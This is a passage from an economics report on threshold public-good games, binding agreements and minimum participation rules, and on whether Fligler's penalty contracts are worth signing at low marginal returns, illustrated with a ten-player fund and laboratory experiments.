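| Threshold, with refund | Share of the population contributing | Chance that a group succeeds |
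|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 42% |
| 7 | 69% | 61% |
| 8 | 84% | 78% |
| 9 | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

A higher threshold makes success more likely here, because each player can rely less on others to reach it. If each player is again unable to contribute one time in ten, the expected group gain is 5.6 at a threshold of six, 9.6 at seven, 13.9 at both eight and nine, and 7.0 at ten. So the case for a threshold a little below the group size doesn't depend on an agreement about who contributes, but the case for a threshold of six is much weaker without one.

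In *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, De Jaegher (2020) finds a related effect without a refund. The good has a fixed size, like prey that a pack of predators can bring down only with enough hunters. If contributing requires a large enough sacrifice, cooperation can evolve at low or high thresholds, but not at those in between.

A threshold can make contributing worthwhile by giving each player a chance of being decisive. With a threshold of six in a group of ten, a player is decisive if exactly five of the other nine contribute. The chance of this is at most 26 percent, even with the most favorable share of contributors in the population, because the number of contributors varies widely between random groups. The best possible chance rises to 39 percent with a threshold of nine and 100 percent with a threshold of ten, since everyone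 is decisive when all the others contribute. Low thresholds have the same advantage as high ones. With a threshold of one, the best possible chance is also 100 percent, since a player is decisive when no one else contributes.

In a growing fund with a low return, this pattern holds only at high thresholds, because below k* even a decisive contribution loses money. If the ten-player fund gives no refunds, contributing can persist only at a threshold of nine or ten. Even at ten, it persists only if more than about 88 percent of the population is already contributing.

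The effect is strongest in small groups and depends on players mixing at random. De Jaegher reports that in simulations where players interact mainly with their neighbours, cooperation is highest at intermediate thresholds.

### When the threshold is uncertain

The argument from decisive contributions assumes that players know the threshold, but often they don't. Residents who petition a council, for example, may not know how many signatures they need.

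McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, analyzes the case where the good has a fixed size and contributions are not refunded. A contribution is wasted if the group falls short anyway or would have succeeded without it. A player should therefore contribute if the chance of making the difference between failure and success is greater than the cost of contributing divided by the value of the good.

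In a group of five with a known threshold of three, each of three contributors is certain to be decisive. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be two, three or four, no contribution has more than a one-in-three chance of being decisive. If contributing costs 0.45 of the good's value, contributions then fall from three to zero. But if it costs only 0.3 of the value, a fourth person contributes, because a one-in-three chance of being decisive is enough to cover that cost. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, the chance falls to one in five and everyone stops contributing. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the good is valuable enough compared with its cost.

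A refund doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the threshold in the ten-player fund is equally likely to be five, six or seven. Seven contributors would guarantee success, but the seventh would expect slightly more from withholding (2.2) than from contributing (2.1). Six contributors are an equilibrium, and their fund fails one time in three. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds more generally that groups often provide too little of the good in every equilibrium. For some kinds of uncertainty, even a tiny amount of it is enough to cause this.

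Uncertainty about the threshold can also make each contribution so unlikely to be decisive that the threshold hardly matters. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2009) consider a good of fixed size. People can give any amount, know only their own value for the good, and get their money back if contributions don't cover the cost. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to a high limit, then in the only equilibrium each person gives half the difference between their own value and the total they expect the others to give, or nothing if that difference is negative.

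With only one equilibrium, the group no longer has to coordinate, but its members give very little. If ten people each value the good at about 1.8, each gives about 0.16 under the formula. Together they contribute about 1.6 towards a good worth 18 to the group, which is less than it is worth to any one of them. If the cost is equally likely to be anything up to 18, they get the good about one time in eleven.

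## The case that players can bind themselves

In the ten-player fund without a threshold, a player who contributes alone loses money, while four who contribute together all gain. If those four could sign an agreement that a court or arbitration board would enforce, they could rely on each other to contribute. But each of the ten would rather be one of the six who benefit without paying, so it isn't obvious that anyone would sign.

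### A game in three stages

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, analyse this problem with a game that extends a model Okada published in 1993. The players share a linear fund with no threshold, and they make their decisions in three stages:

1. Each player says whether they are willing to join an agreement, without knowing what the others will say.
2. The volunteers learn how many of them there are, and vote. The agreement takes effect only if every volunteer accepts it. The other players have no vote and cannot join later.
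3. Everyone chooses a contribution. A member of the agreement who holds money back pays a penalty equal to the amount held back. Outsiders choose freely.

In the last stage, a member who keeps one unit gains 1 − m but pays a penalty of 1, so members contribute everything. Outsiders, who face no penalty, contribute nothing. In the second stage, the volunteers should accept if there are at least k* of them, where k* is the size of the smallest profitable group (four when m is 0.3).

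The first stage then looks like this for the ten players, if running the agreement costs nothing:

| Volunteers | Result of the vote | Each volunteer ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rejected | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Accepted | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | Accepted | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | Accepted | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | Accepted | 3.0 | (none) |

If all ten players volunteer, any one of them can withdraw and get 3.7 instead of 3.0, because the other nine will go ahead anyway. The same is true with five volunteers, where one who withdraws gets 2.2 instead of 1.5. But if one of four volunteers withdraws, the other three would get only 0.9 each under the agreement, so they reject it and everyone ends with 1. The player who withdrew gets 1 instead of 1.2. No outsider wants to join the four either, because joining would reduce their payoff from 2.2 to 1.5.

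An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed only their own choice would be worse off. Kosfeld and colleagues prove that in a strict equilibrium of this game, the agreement has exactly the smallest number of members that makes it profitable.

The game also has equilibria that are not strict. In one, all ten players volunteer and plan to reject any agreement with fewer members. Anyone who withdrew would end with 1 instead of 3, so nobody withdraws. This plan is weak because, after a withdrawal, the nine remaining volunteers would have to turn down 2.7 each and settle for 1. In another equilibrium, the volunteers vote no however many of them there are, because a single yes vote cannot change the result.

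Even in the strict equilibrium, the players must decide which four of them join. The agreement is also not a strong equilibrium, because four of the six outsiders could gain by forming a second coalition, although each of them would then want to leave it.

### How the wish to defect holds the agreement together

When one of the four members leaves, the other three play a restricted game of the kind Fligler describes. They do better if all three withhold than if all three contribute, so an incentive that made them contribute would leave each of them 0.1 worse off.

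But this is also why the agreement survives. The fourth player stays because they know the other three would otherwise stop contributing. If some earlier arrangement forced the three to contribute whatever happened, the fourth could leave and end with 1.9, compared with 1.2 for staying.

Fligler is therefore right about what the last three players want. That is a reason to make the commitments conditional, so that they bind the members only if enough of them sign, but it doesn't show that incentives are useless to the group. The flood barrier towns had a problem because the law obliged eight of them to pay regardless of what the other two did.

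A marginal return above one half, which Fligler's condition requires, makes agreements smaller. At a return of 0.6, any two players gain by contributing together, so two or more volunteers will always accept an agreement. Members can then leave without ending the agreement until only two remain. The table shows the share of the possible gain that ten players secure in the strict equilibrium at different returns.

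| Marginal return | Members | Gain to the group | Gain if all ten contributed | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 9 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 20% |

Doubling the return from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the group's potential gain by 30 but its actual gain by only 2. The share of the potential gain that the group secures is the number of members divided by the number of players, since every contributor adds the same amount to the group's total.

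Anything else that raises the smallest profitable size also makes the agreement larger. Suppose the ten players have a return of 0.3 and the members split an arbitrator's fee of 1 unit equally. Four members would end with 0.95 each, so they would reject the agreement. Five would end with 1.3 each and accept it. The group gains 9 after paying the arbitrator, more than the 8 it gained when arbitration was free. A threshold in the fund has a similar effect. With a threshold of six and a refund, five members cannot get the good by themselves, so the agreement needs six members and the group gains 12.

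### Environmental treaties

The models of environmental treaties mentioned earlier, by Barrett (1994) and by Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), lead to the same prediction where no government can make countries join. Members choose the contributions that are best for them jointly, without voting on whether the agreement takes effect. In a linear fund, this means contributing everything if there are at least k* members and nothing otherwise. The smallest profitable coalition is again the only stable one. McEvoy's *Not It* proves this for a fund in which each player either contributes or doesn't.

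McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) point out in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* that theoretical predictions have been pessimistic since Barrett's paper. Stable coalitions are large when the benefits of cooperating are small compared with the costs, but small when cooperation could achieve a great deal. They are also fragile, because a single departure leaves the remaining members worse off than they would be with no agreement.

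The size of the stable coalition depends on the costs. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, test a model in which each additional unit costs a player more than the last. The stable coalition in this model has three players, however valuable the good is. A treaty that requires smaller contributions can attract more members. If it requires only half the contribution that would be best for the members jointly, the predicted coalition has six players.

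The prediction about large and small gains has not held up well in laboratory experiments. Burger and Kolstad found that coalitions grew when the good became more valuable.

### Minimum participation rules

Most treaties also state how many countries must ratify them before they take effect. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, give the Kyoto Protocol as an example. At least 55 parties had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least 55 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 1990. Every country on the shores of the north-east Atlantic had to ratify the convention that protects its marine environment. According to a study by Rutz that the paper cites, almost all environmental treaties have such a rule.

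A minimum participation rule sets a threshold for signatures instead of money. If the ten players' agreement takes effect only with eight members, each of the eight ends with 2.4. If one of them stays out, the agreement fails and that player ends with 1. Gerber and colleagues show that when the required number is large enough for members to gain, exactly that number join or the agreement fails. If the rule requires all ten players, full contribution becomes a strict equilibrium. The players no longer have to believe that nine volunteers would turn down a profitable agreement, because an agreement among nine cannot take effect.

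Players then have to believe that the rule will be kept. If nine players sign and the tenth doesn't, all nine would like to drop the requirement and go ahead, just as contributors who narrowly miss a threshold would like to waive it. Even if a treaty specifies the number required, its signatories can write a new treaty.

A strict rule has a practical drawback too, since one mistaken or stubborn player can prevent the agreement. To test whether a looser rule works better, Gerber and colleagues had 49 groups of four students play ten rounds with 20 units each and a marginal return of 0.4. At that return, an agreement needed at least three members to be profitable. Some groups required all four players to join, and others required at least three. The rest first tried for all four and, if that failed, could try again for three.

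| Members required | Rounds with an agreement | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 53% | 12.4 |

Loosening the rule did not produce more agreements. The differences in the first column are small enough to be chance, but groups that needed only three members contributed clearly less than the other two sets of groups. Players were more likely to join when everyone's signature was necessary. When only three were needed, most agreements had three members, and players were less likely to join in the round after a three-member agreement. The fourth player typically contributed little, 2.5 units on average.

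The return was below one half in all these groups, so once any two members had committed, the other two would have done better if both withheld. The groups still formed agreements in about half of the rounds, and a rule that included every member worked at least as well as the alternatives.

### Four players who could vote

Kosfeld and colleagues tested their own three-stage game at the University of Amsterdam. Groups of four played 20 rounds together, and each player received 20 points per round. The marginal return was 0.4 for eleven groups and 0.65 for another eleven. An agreement cost its members 2 points in total, and it needed at least three members to be profitable at the lower return and two at the higher one. Once the volunteers accepted an agreement, the computer contributed all their points, so nobody could break it.

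One return is below one half and the other is above it, although the experimenters chose them to vary the smallest profitable size, not to test Fligler's condition. If an agreement were pointless below one half, it should have helped only the second set of groups, but the results were closer to the opposite.

| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements accepted, out of those proposed | 43% | 61% |
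| Average contribution with the option of an agreement | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution in groups without the option | 5.0 | 12.4 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved with the option | 51% | 70% |
| Share achieved without it | 25% | 62% |

At the lower return, the option to make an agreement more than doubled contributions. At the higher return, contributions were already high without that option, and adding it made no statistically significant difference over all 20 rounds. With only eleven groups at each return, the experiment cannot show that agreements are generally more useful when returns are low. But it is good evidence that they can be useful at a return where Fligler's condition fails.

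The agreements were not the ones that the strict equilibrium predicts. All four players belonged to 83 percent of the agreements at the lower return and 68 percent at the higher one. The votes show why:

| Number of volunteers | Accepted at a return of 0.4 | Accepted at a return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

(The 69 and 91 percent also appear in Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), the working paper that preceded the article.) The lower figure partly reflects slow learning. In the last five rounds, groups with a return of 0.4 accepted 94 percent of the agreements that everyone had volunteered for.

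The small agreements that the theory predicts usually failed because the volunteers voted them down. Volunteers also expected the larger agreements that formed. On average, they put the chance that all the other players would volunteer at more than 60 percent, and they thought it unlikely that exactly the smallest profitable number would.

### Why volunteers reject profitable agreements

At the lower return, three volunteers would each have earned 23.3 points from an agreement, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, but they rejected it 77 percent of the time. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness. The player who stayed out would have had 44 points, and some volunteers may have preferred giving up 3.3 points to earning so much less than that player.

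The article makes this precise with a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player's satisfaction falls in proportion to the average amount by which other players are ahead. At the lower return, a volunteer rejects a three-member agreement if being one point behind on average is at least 0.48 times as bad as losing a point. At the higher return, the agreement would bring each member 38.3 points, so a volunteer who rejects it gives up much more, and the figure rises to 2.66. (The article prints 2.23, but its own formula gives that value only for a return of 0.6.) The model therefore predicts fewer rejections at the higher return, which is what the experiment found (63 percent, compared with 77 percent at the lower return).

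Something similar can happen between countries. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans.

Volunteers may also have rejected small agreements as a tactic. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so turning down an agreement in one round could bring the missing player back in the next. The 2006 working paper follows four groups that usually had all four players in an agreement. In each, one player stayed out at least once. The other three then rejected the smaller agreement and cut their contributions sharply, and in three of the groups the missing player returned in the following round. (In the fourth, the first such departure came in the last round.)

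These groups carried out the threat that looked doubtful in theory. Doing so is less of a sacrifice when the return is low, since the three volunteers each gave up only 3.3 points, compared with 18.3 at the higher return. Fairness and tactics both lead to the same vote here, so it is hard to tell which motivated the players.

The rules also affect how often agreements take effect. At the same return of 0.4, three-member agreements took effect in 7 percent of all rounds in Amsterdam and in 35 percent of rounds in the experiment by Gerber and colleagues where three signatures were enough. Players in the Gerber experiment had no vote after joining, so they couldn't reject an agreement once they saw that someone had stayed out.

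### Groups of eight and twelve

A unanimous vote among four people is much easier to win than one among twelve. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the three-stage game with 308 participants in groups of four, eight and twelve. They kept the multiplier at 2.4, so the marginal return was 0.6 in groups of four, 0.3 in groups of eight and 0.2 in groups of twelve. The translated instructions give 0.15 for the largest groups, which does not match the multiplier they state. Each player had 10 points a round, and members of an agreement each paid 1 point to run it.

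| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal return | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Smallest profitable agreement | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rounds in which an agreement took effect | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Proposed agreements for which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Accepted when everyone volunteered | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Accepted when at least three quarters, but not all, did | 44% | 11% | 13% |

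Detemple and Kosfeld say agreements "almost never" formed in the larger groups, which is a little strong for 15 and 11 percent, but the fall is large. The rate fell because larger groups rarely had everyone volunteer, and when nearly everyone did, the volunteers usually failed to agree.

Most players were willing to accept an agreement that left a few people out. About a fifth of those who faced the choice were never willing to, and this share was similar in all three group sizes. Under a unanimity rule, one such player can block an agreement. At least one was present in 42 percent of the groups of four, 77 percent of the groups of eight and 90 percent of the groups of twelve.

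Larger groups are more likely to include someone who always refuses. If each player has a one in five chance of being such a person, and one member of the group stays out, the chance that all the remaining players accept is 51 percent in a group of four, 21 percent in a group of eight and 9 percent in a group of twelve. The actual rates when a single player was missing were 44, 12 and 28 percent. Groups of twelve did better than the calculation suggests, but only eight of those groups ever faced this vote.

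Rejecting incomplete agreements, which had brought missing players back in Amsterdam, was also less effective in the larger groups. After the others rejected an agreement that covered nearly everyone, players who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 percent in the larger groups.

Fairness alone doesn't explain some of these votes well. When eleven of twelve players volunteer, an agreement gives each of them 21 points and the player who didn't volunteer 32. Without the agreement, each volunteer would get 10 if nobody contributed. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, a volunteer would reject the agreement only if being one point behind the other players on average were more than eleven times as bad as losing a point. The people who always refused when someone hadn't volunteered may have been following a principle or a tactic. They didn't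 object to the agreement itself, since they nearly always accepted it when everyone had volunteered.

### Group size or low returns?

Agreements became rare in the same groups in which the marginal return fell below one half, which is consistent with Fligler. However, the experiment changed group size and the return together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the decline in agreements.

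Group size and the return are hard to separate even in principle. With the multiplier fixed, an agreement becomes profitable at about the same share of the group, whatever the group's size. Detemple and Kosfeld wanted to compare equally profitable agreements, so they let the return fall in larger groups. They could have kept the return at 0.6 in groups of twelve by raising the multiplier to 7.2. But then two players out of twelve would have been enough for a profitable agreement, compared with two out of four in the small groups, and full contribution would have been worth three times as much.

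Parts of the pattern suggest an effect of group size rather than of the return. The share of players who always refuse did not change noticeably between groups, and the number of people who can veto an agreement depends on how many volunteer, not on what a contribution returns. The Amsterdam experiment changed only the return, from 0.65 to 0.4, and the difference in how often agreements took effect could have been due to chance. But a low return may explain why players in the larger groups contributed less after an agreement failed (2.15 and 1.60 points, compared with 3.70 in the groups of four).

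Experiments with different rules are better evidence on whether low returns alone prevent agreements. McEvoy and Stranlund report on groups of ten in which each player could join an agreement or stay out. In one version, a contribution cost 7 experimental dollars and was worth 3 to every player, a marginal return of about 0.43. In another, it cost 15.10 and was still worth 3, a return of about 0.20. The smallest profitable agreement had three members in the first version and six in the second.

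The players had a minute to decide, in any order, and a screen showed how many had joined, how many had refused and how many more the agreement needed. If enough joined, the computer made their contributions without a vote. Agreements took effect in 96 percent of trials at the higher return and 62 percent at the lower one. Both returns are below one half, and the lower one is the same as in Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of twelve, where agreements took effect in 11 percent of rounds. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a low return in a large group doesn't rule out agreements when players can see what is needed and nobody has a veto.

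The lower return still reduced cooperation somewhat. It raised the number of members needed and widened the gap in earnings between members and outsiders, since outsiders avoid the cost of contributing. McEvoy and Stranlund added two versions to separate these effects. The table shows how often agreements took effect.

| | Outsiders 7 dollars ahead | Outsiders 15 dollars ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Three members needed | 96% | 75% |
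| Six members needed | 87% | 62% |

The wider gap reduced the number of agreements whether three or six members were needed. Requiring more members had a smaller and less certain effect. The students in the two added versions came from a different university, so some caution is needed, but the results suggest that resentment of outsiders matters more than the difficulty of assembling six people.

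McEvoy uses the two original versions to study the order in which players decide. In theory, the first players to decide should refuse to join, so that the rest must join for the agreement to take effect. With the higher return, an agreement needed three members. Most of the early deciders joined, and 70 percent of the agreements that took effect were larger than necessary. With the lower return, an agreement needed six members. At least half of the players in each of the first four positions refused, and 88 percent of agreements had exactly six members. Agreements that needed six members failed more often, so the average number of contributors over all trials was about the same, 4.1 with the higher return and 3.8 with the lower.

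### The terms of the agreement and who enforces it

The agreements described so far required members to contribute everything. Dannenberg and colleagues tested less demanding agreements in groups of ten. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the members jointly, 3.5 players joined on average, close to the three that theory predicts. Contributions were no higher than in groups that couldn't form a coalition. Halving the requirement should have attracted more members, but only 3.2 players joined on average, and contributions fell.

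Coalitions worked better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. On average 5.1 players joined, and contributions rose by about a fifth compared with groups that had no coalition. Members could see how many people had joined before they made their proposals, so joining committed them to less, and they proposed less ambitious minimums in larger coalitions. The best results came when all ten players had to take part in setting the minimum. Contributions were then about 80 percent higher than without any minimum.

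In most of these experiments, the computer carried out whatever the players agreed. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to check that members pay and act if they don't. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues studied that problem in 2008 by letting members break their commitments and having them pay for an outside enforcer. In theory, this should not have reduced contributions, but Dannenberg and colleagues report that average provision of the good fell when members had to pay for enforcement themselves.

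## Whether a penalty contract is worth signing at low returns

In most of those experiments, members of an agreement could not break it. Under Fligler's penalty contract, each player agrees before the game to destroy part of their own payoff if they withhold. Players can still withhold, but they lose more than they gain by doing so. Nobody else receives the destroyed money, and if the contract works, none is destroyed because everyone contributes.

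A penalty contract still gives players a reason to contribute when the marginal return is below one half. Whether it is worth signing depends on what they expect to happen without it.

### Six extra years for confessing

Fligler introduces the contract using the prisoner's dilemma. Before the police question them, the two suspects agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. The table gives one suspect's payoff, which is 11 minus the years served.

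| What the suspects do | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Only this suspect confesses | 11 | 5 |
| Both stay silent | 10 | 10 |
| Both confess | 6 | 0 |
| Only the other suspect confesses | 1 | 1 |

With six extra years for confessing, silence now brings a shorter sentence whatever the other suspect does (10 years instead of 11, or 1 instead of 6). Both therefore stay silent and serve one year each.

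The penalty has to outweigh the gain from confessing in every case. That gain is 1 if the other suspect stays silent and 5 if the other confesses. A penalty of 2 would cover only the first case. If both confessed they would have 4 each, and a suspect who switched to silence would have 1, so confessing together would still be an equilibrium. Fligler's rule is therefore

penalty = largest gain from defecting, over everything the others might do + a small margin

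With a margin of 1, the rule gives the six years. If players have several contribution levels, Fligler works out the largest gain from each step down, adds these gains up and increases the margin at every step, so that a player loses more than they gain from each step down. The rule fixes the amounts, so the players only have to decide whether to sign.

In a linear fund, a player who withholds a unit gains 1 − m, so the penalty is 1 − m + e, where e is the margin. With a marginal return of 0.3 and a margin of 0.01, it comes to 0.71. A threshold with a refund does not change this amount, because withholding gains 0.7 if the fund reaches its threshold anyway and nothing, or less than nothing, if it doesn't. (Fligler does not work through the ten-player fund. The figures for it in this section are calculations made for this report.)

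### Three theorems

A penalty that deters each player separately may not deter a group. In Fligler's game where three players get 8 each by cooperating, any two who defect together get 11 each. The penalty under the rule is 2, which makes full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium. But two players who defect together still get 9 each after the penalty, so full cooperation isn't a strong equilibrium.

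Fligler's first theorem shows that this cannot happen if every pair of players is in a prisoner's dilemma regardless of what the others do. In such a game, the contract makes full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium, and that equilibrium is strong. Every restricted game also has a single Nash equilibrium, which is strong and in which each player cooperates as far as the restriction allows.

The second theorem covers players who sign and then lose the option to cooperate. Fligler reduces their penalties so that the contract never leaves them worse off than if nobody cooperated. Full cooperation is still a strong equilibrium, but the theorem no longer establishes that it is the only one. For restricted games, the theorem also requires that at least one player's penalty stay at its full amount when the others cooperate as much as they can.

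The third theorem extends this result to a fund with a threshold and a refund, and also shows that signing is a dominant strategy. For a linear fund, these results assume a multiplier above n/2.

### Paying the other player instead

Older proposals have players pay each other instead of destroying money. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) describe a two-stage mechanism that Hal Varian published in 1994. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player first offers to pay the other for cooperating, and then they play the game. James Andreoni and Varian tested the mechanism in an experiment in 1999 and found support for it.

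Fligler objects that a player may have to give away part of the gain from cooperation. In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 7 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. Player 2 would gain 4 by defecting, so player 1 has to offer more than 4. Player 1 would gain only 2, so an offer of 3 from player 2 is enough. After both payments, player 1 has a little less than 6 instead of 7.

Fines avoid this because nobody pays them when everyone cooperates. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, lets each player in a prisoner's dilemma choose a fine to pay the other after defecting alone. The fine has to be at least as large as the defector's gain, and no larger than the harm to the other player. If it were larger, the other player would rather receive the fine than have both cooperate. In the suspects' game, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 and costs the cooperator 9,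 so fines from 1 to 9 can support cooperation. (Fines up to 5 leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium.)

The same bounds rule out a workable fine between two contributors to a linear fund when the marginal return, m, is below one half. If one player withholds a unit, that player gains 1 − m and the other loses m, so the fine must be at least 1 − m and at most m. At a return of 0.3, the fine would have to be at least 0.7, but the other player loses only 0.3 and would profit from the withholding once the fine was paid. The boundary of one half that Fligler found for pairs therefore also applies to fines that one player pays another.

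### When two players share the fine

With three or more players, fines can give a group a reason to defect. In Fligler's example, full cooperation gives the three players 7, 7 and 11. If only player 1 defects, the payoffs are 16, 5 and 3. A fine of 10 would exceed the 9 that player 1 gains by defecting.

If player 1's fine of 10 goes entirely to player 2, the payoffs after player 1 defects are 6, 15 and 3. Players 1 and 2 then have 21 between them, compared with 14 from cooperating, so player 2 can pay player 1 to defect and leave both better off. Splitting the fine equally between players 2 and 3 doesn't solve the problem, because the payoffs are then 6, 10 and 8. If player 2 passes 2 to player 1, both end with 8 instead of 7. If player 1 had to destroy the 10, players 1 and 2 would have only 11 between them, less than the 14 from cooperating.

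Fligler concludes that penalty contracts are "more effective in every way" than contracts with transfers. That is too strong for a linear fund, because the number of players who share the fine matters. Suppose all ten players have agreed to contribute, but one arranges with everyone who would receive the fine to withhold. The fine moves between members of this group, so its size doesn't affect their total.

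| Who receives the fine, in equal shares | Joint gain to the withholder and the recipients |
|---|---|
| One other player | 0.4 |
| Two other players | 0.1 |
| Three other players | −0.2 |
| All nine other players | −2.0 |

A player who withholds one unit keeps 1, but everyone in the group, including that player, loses 0.3. A withholder and three recipients of the fine make four people, the smallest group that profits from contributing, and together they lose 1.2 when the unit is withheld. A fine just above 0.7 therefore prevents any group from gaining by withholding, provided the fine is split equally among at least three other players. Dividing it among all nine others works as well as destroying it, and no money is lost if someone withholds by mistake.

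Sharing the fine also has a legal advantage. Qin notes that common-law courts won't enforce an agreed payment that appears to exceed the actual harm. Withholding one unit costs the other nine players a total of 2.7, far more than a fine of 0.71. In any linear fund, a fine just above 1 − m is less than the harm to the others as long as the multiplier exceeds 1 by more than the fine exceeds 1 − m.

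Letting players design transfers freely is less reliable. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which every player first announces payments that depend on the outcome. They concluded that this does not generally lead to efficient outcomes, according to *Game Mining* (Bono and Wolpert, 2024).

### Who destroys the money

Fligler's contract needs an outsider who will collect the forfeited money, or at least make sure it is destroyed, and who won't secretly return it for a share of the gain. In the ten-player fund, a player who withholds and gets the whole penalty back is 0.7 better off, and can share this with the outsider. Raising the penalty doesn't prevent this deal if the outsider returns all of it.

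Paying the forfeited money into the fund weakens the penalty, though it might seem less wasteful. The player who pays gets back 0.3 of every unit, as everyone does, so the penalty for withholding one unit would have to be more than one unit to deter it.

The collector should also have no stake in how the game ends. Bono and Wolpert study outsiders who profit by selling players contracts whose payments depend on the outcome. In their example, two phone makers would earn $1 million and $500,000 without a contract. An outside firm earns about $160,000 by selling the first company a contract that raises that company's earnings to about $1.5 million. The second company's earnings fall to about $333,000. They also find that an outsider can sometimes offer contracts that each player has reason to accept whatever the other does, but that leave both worse off than if neither had accepted.

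Another difficulty is that a penalty that works is never imposed. In *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, Dubey and Sahi (2024) doubt the credibility of transfers that players promise only for outcomes that never occur. A court gains credibility by carrying out transfers publicly, but it never has to carry out these. They also point out that large enough threats can sustain almost any outcome, including bad ones. They therefore exclude such transfers, and suggest that agreements to destroy goods could be restricted in the same way. That restriction would rule out a penalty contract, since its penalties apply only to choices that nobody makes when it works.

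A deposit would make the penalty more believable. Qin mentions performance bonds and escrow accounts, which are standard in construction and property deals. In the ten-player fund, each player could hand their unit to an outsider before the game. The outsider would pay it into the fund if the player chose to contribute, and otherwise destroy 0.71 and return 0.29. This doesn't remove the temptation to make a secret deal, but it settles whether the player will have the money to pay. (Fligler suggests treating unpaid penalties as debts if everyone agrees to this before signing.)

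### The penalty at a return of 0.3

Fligler's theorems don't cover a return of 0.3, but in the linear fund the incentive survives there.

Suppose all ten players have signed a contract with the full penalty, and s of them withhold together while the other players' contributions still meet the threshold. Compared with full contribution, each of the s players keeps 1 unit, loses m for every member of the group who withholds, and pays the penalty of 1 − m + e. Each member's payoff changes by

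1 − sm − (1 − m + e) = −(s − 1)m − e

This is negative for any positive marginal return, however small. One player who withholds loses only the margin. In a larger group, each member also loses because the others withhold. With a threshold of six and a penalty of 0.71, the results are:

| Players who withhold together | Each of them ends with | Change from full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.99 | −0.01 |
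| 2 | 2.69 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 2.39 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 2.09 | −0.91 |

The formula doesn't apply when five or more players withhold, because the fund then falls short of its threshold. The organiser returns the other contributions, and everyone has 1 before penalties. Even if the contract excuses penalties when the fund fails, each player ends up with 2 less than if everyone had contributed.

Side payments don't change these results. As long as the threshold is met, each unit withheld reduces the total payoff of a group of s members by (s − 1)m + e, no matter how many of them withhold. Full contribution is therefore still a strong equilibrium in Fligler's sense.

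The contract also gets the last two players to contribute when the other eight are certain to do so. Without it, both would withhold and end up with 3.4 each. With it, each ends up with 3.0 if both contribute and 2.69 if both withhold, and a player who withholds alone ends up with 2.99. Contributing is now the best choice for both, but each is 0.4 worse off than without the contract.

A penalty can make people contribute even to a fund that wastes money, so its effect on behaviour doesn't show that it is worth having. If the marginal return were 0.05, ten contributed units would return a total of 5, and everyone would end with 0.5 instead of 1. A penalty of 0.96 would still make contributing everyone's best choice. Players can avoid this loss only by refusing to sign, so the test of the contract is whether they sign it.

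### When too few players can pay

A player who signs the contract may later be unable to contribute. The full penalty would then punish them for something they didn't choose, so Fligler caps it at the amount that would bring them down to what they would have had if nobody cooperated. A player already at or below that level pays nothing.

In the ten-player fund, that level is 1. At low returns, the reduction can remove the incentive for players who can still contribute. The table shows a fund with no threshold in which only some players can pay and the rest contribute nothing.

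| Players able to pay | Each of them gets if all contribute | One who withholds gets, before any penalty | After the full penalty | After the reduced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

If only three players can contribute, one who withholds while the other two contribute has 1.6 before the penalty. Fligler's reduction lowers the penalty from 0.71 to 0.6, so this player ends with 1.0, more than the 0.9 from contributing. All three therefore withhold. The contract fails whenever fewer than k* players can contribute, and here k* is four.

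The three players are better off without the full penalty, which would have made them contribute and end with 0.9 each instead of 1.0. The seven who couldn't contribute would have preferred the full penalty, because the three contributions would have been worth 0.9 to each of them.

A refund threshold of at least four removes this case. If only three players can pay, the organiser returns their money, everyone ends with 1, and the reduced penalty is zero. If the fund reaches a threshold of four or more, every contributor ends with at least 1.2. A threshold of six has the same effect and also returns the money when only four or five players can pay.

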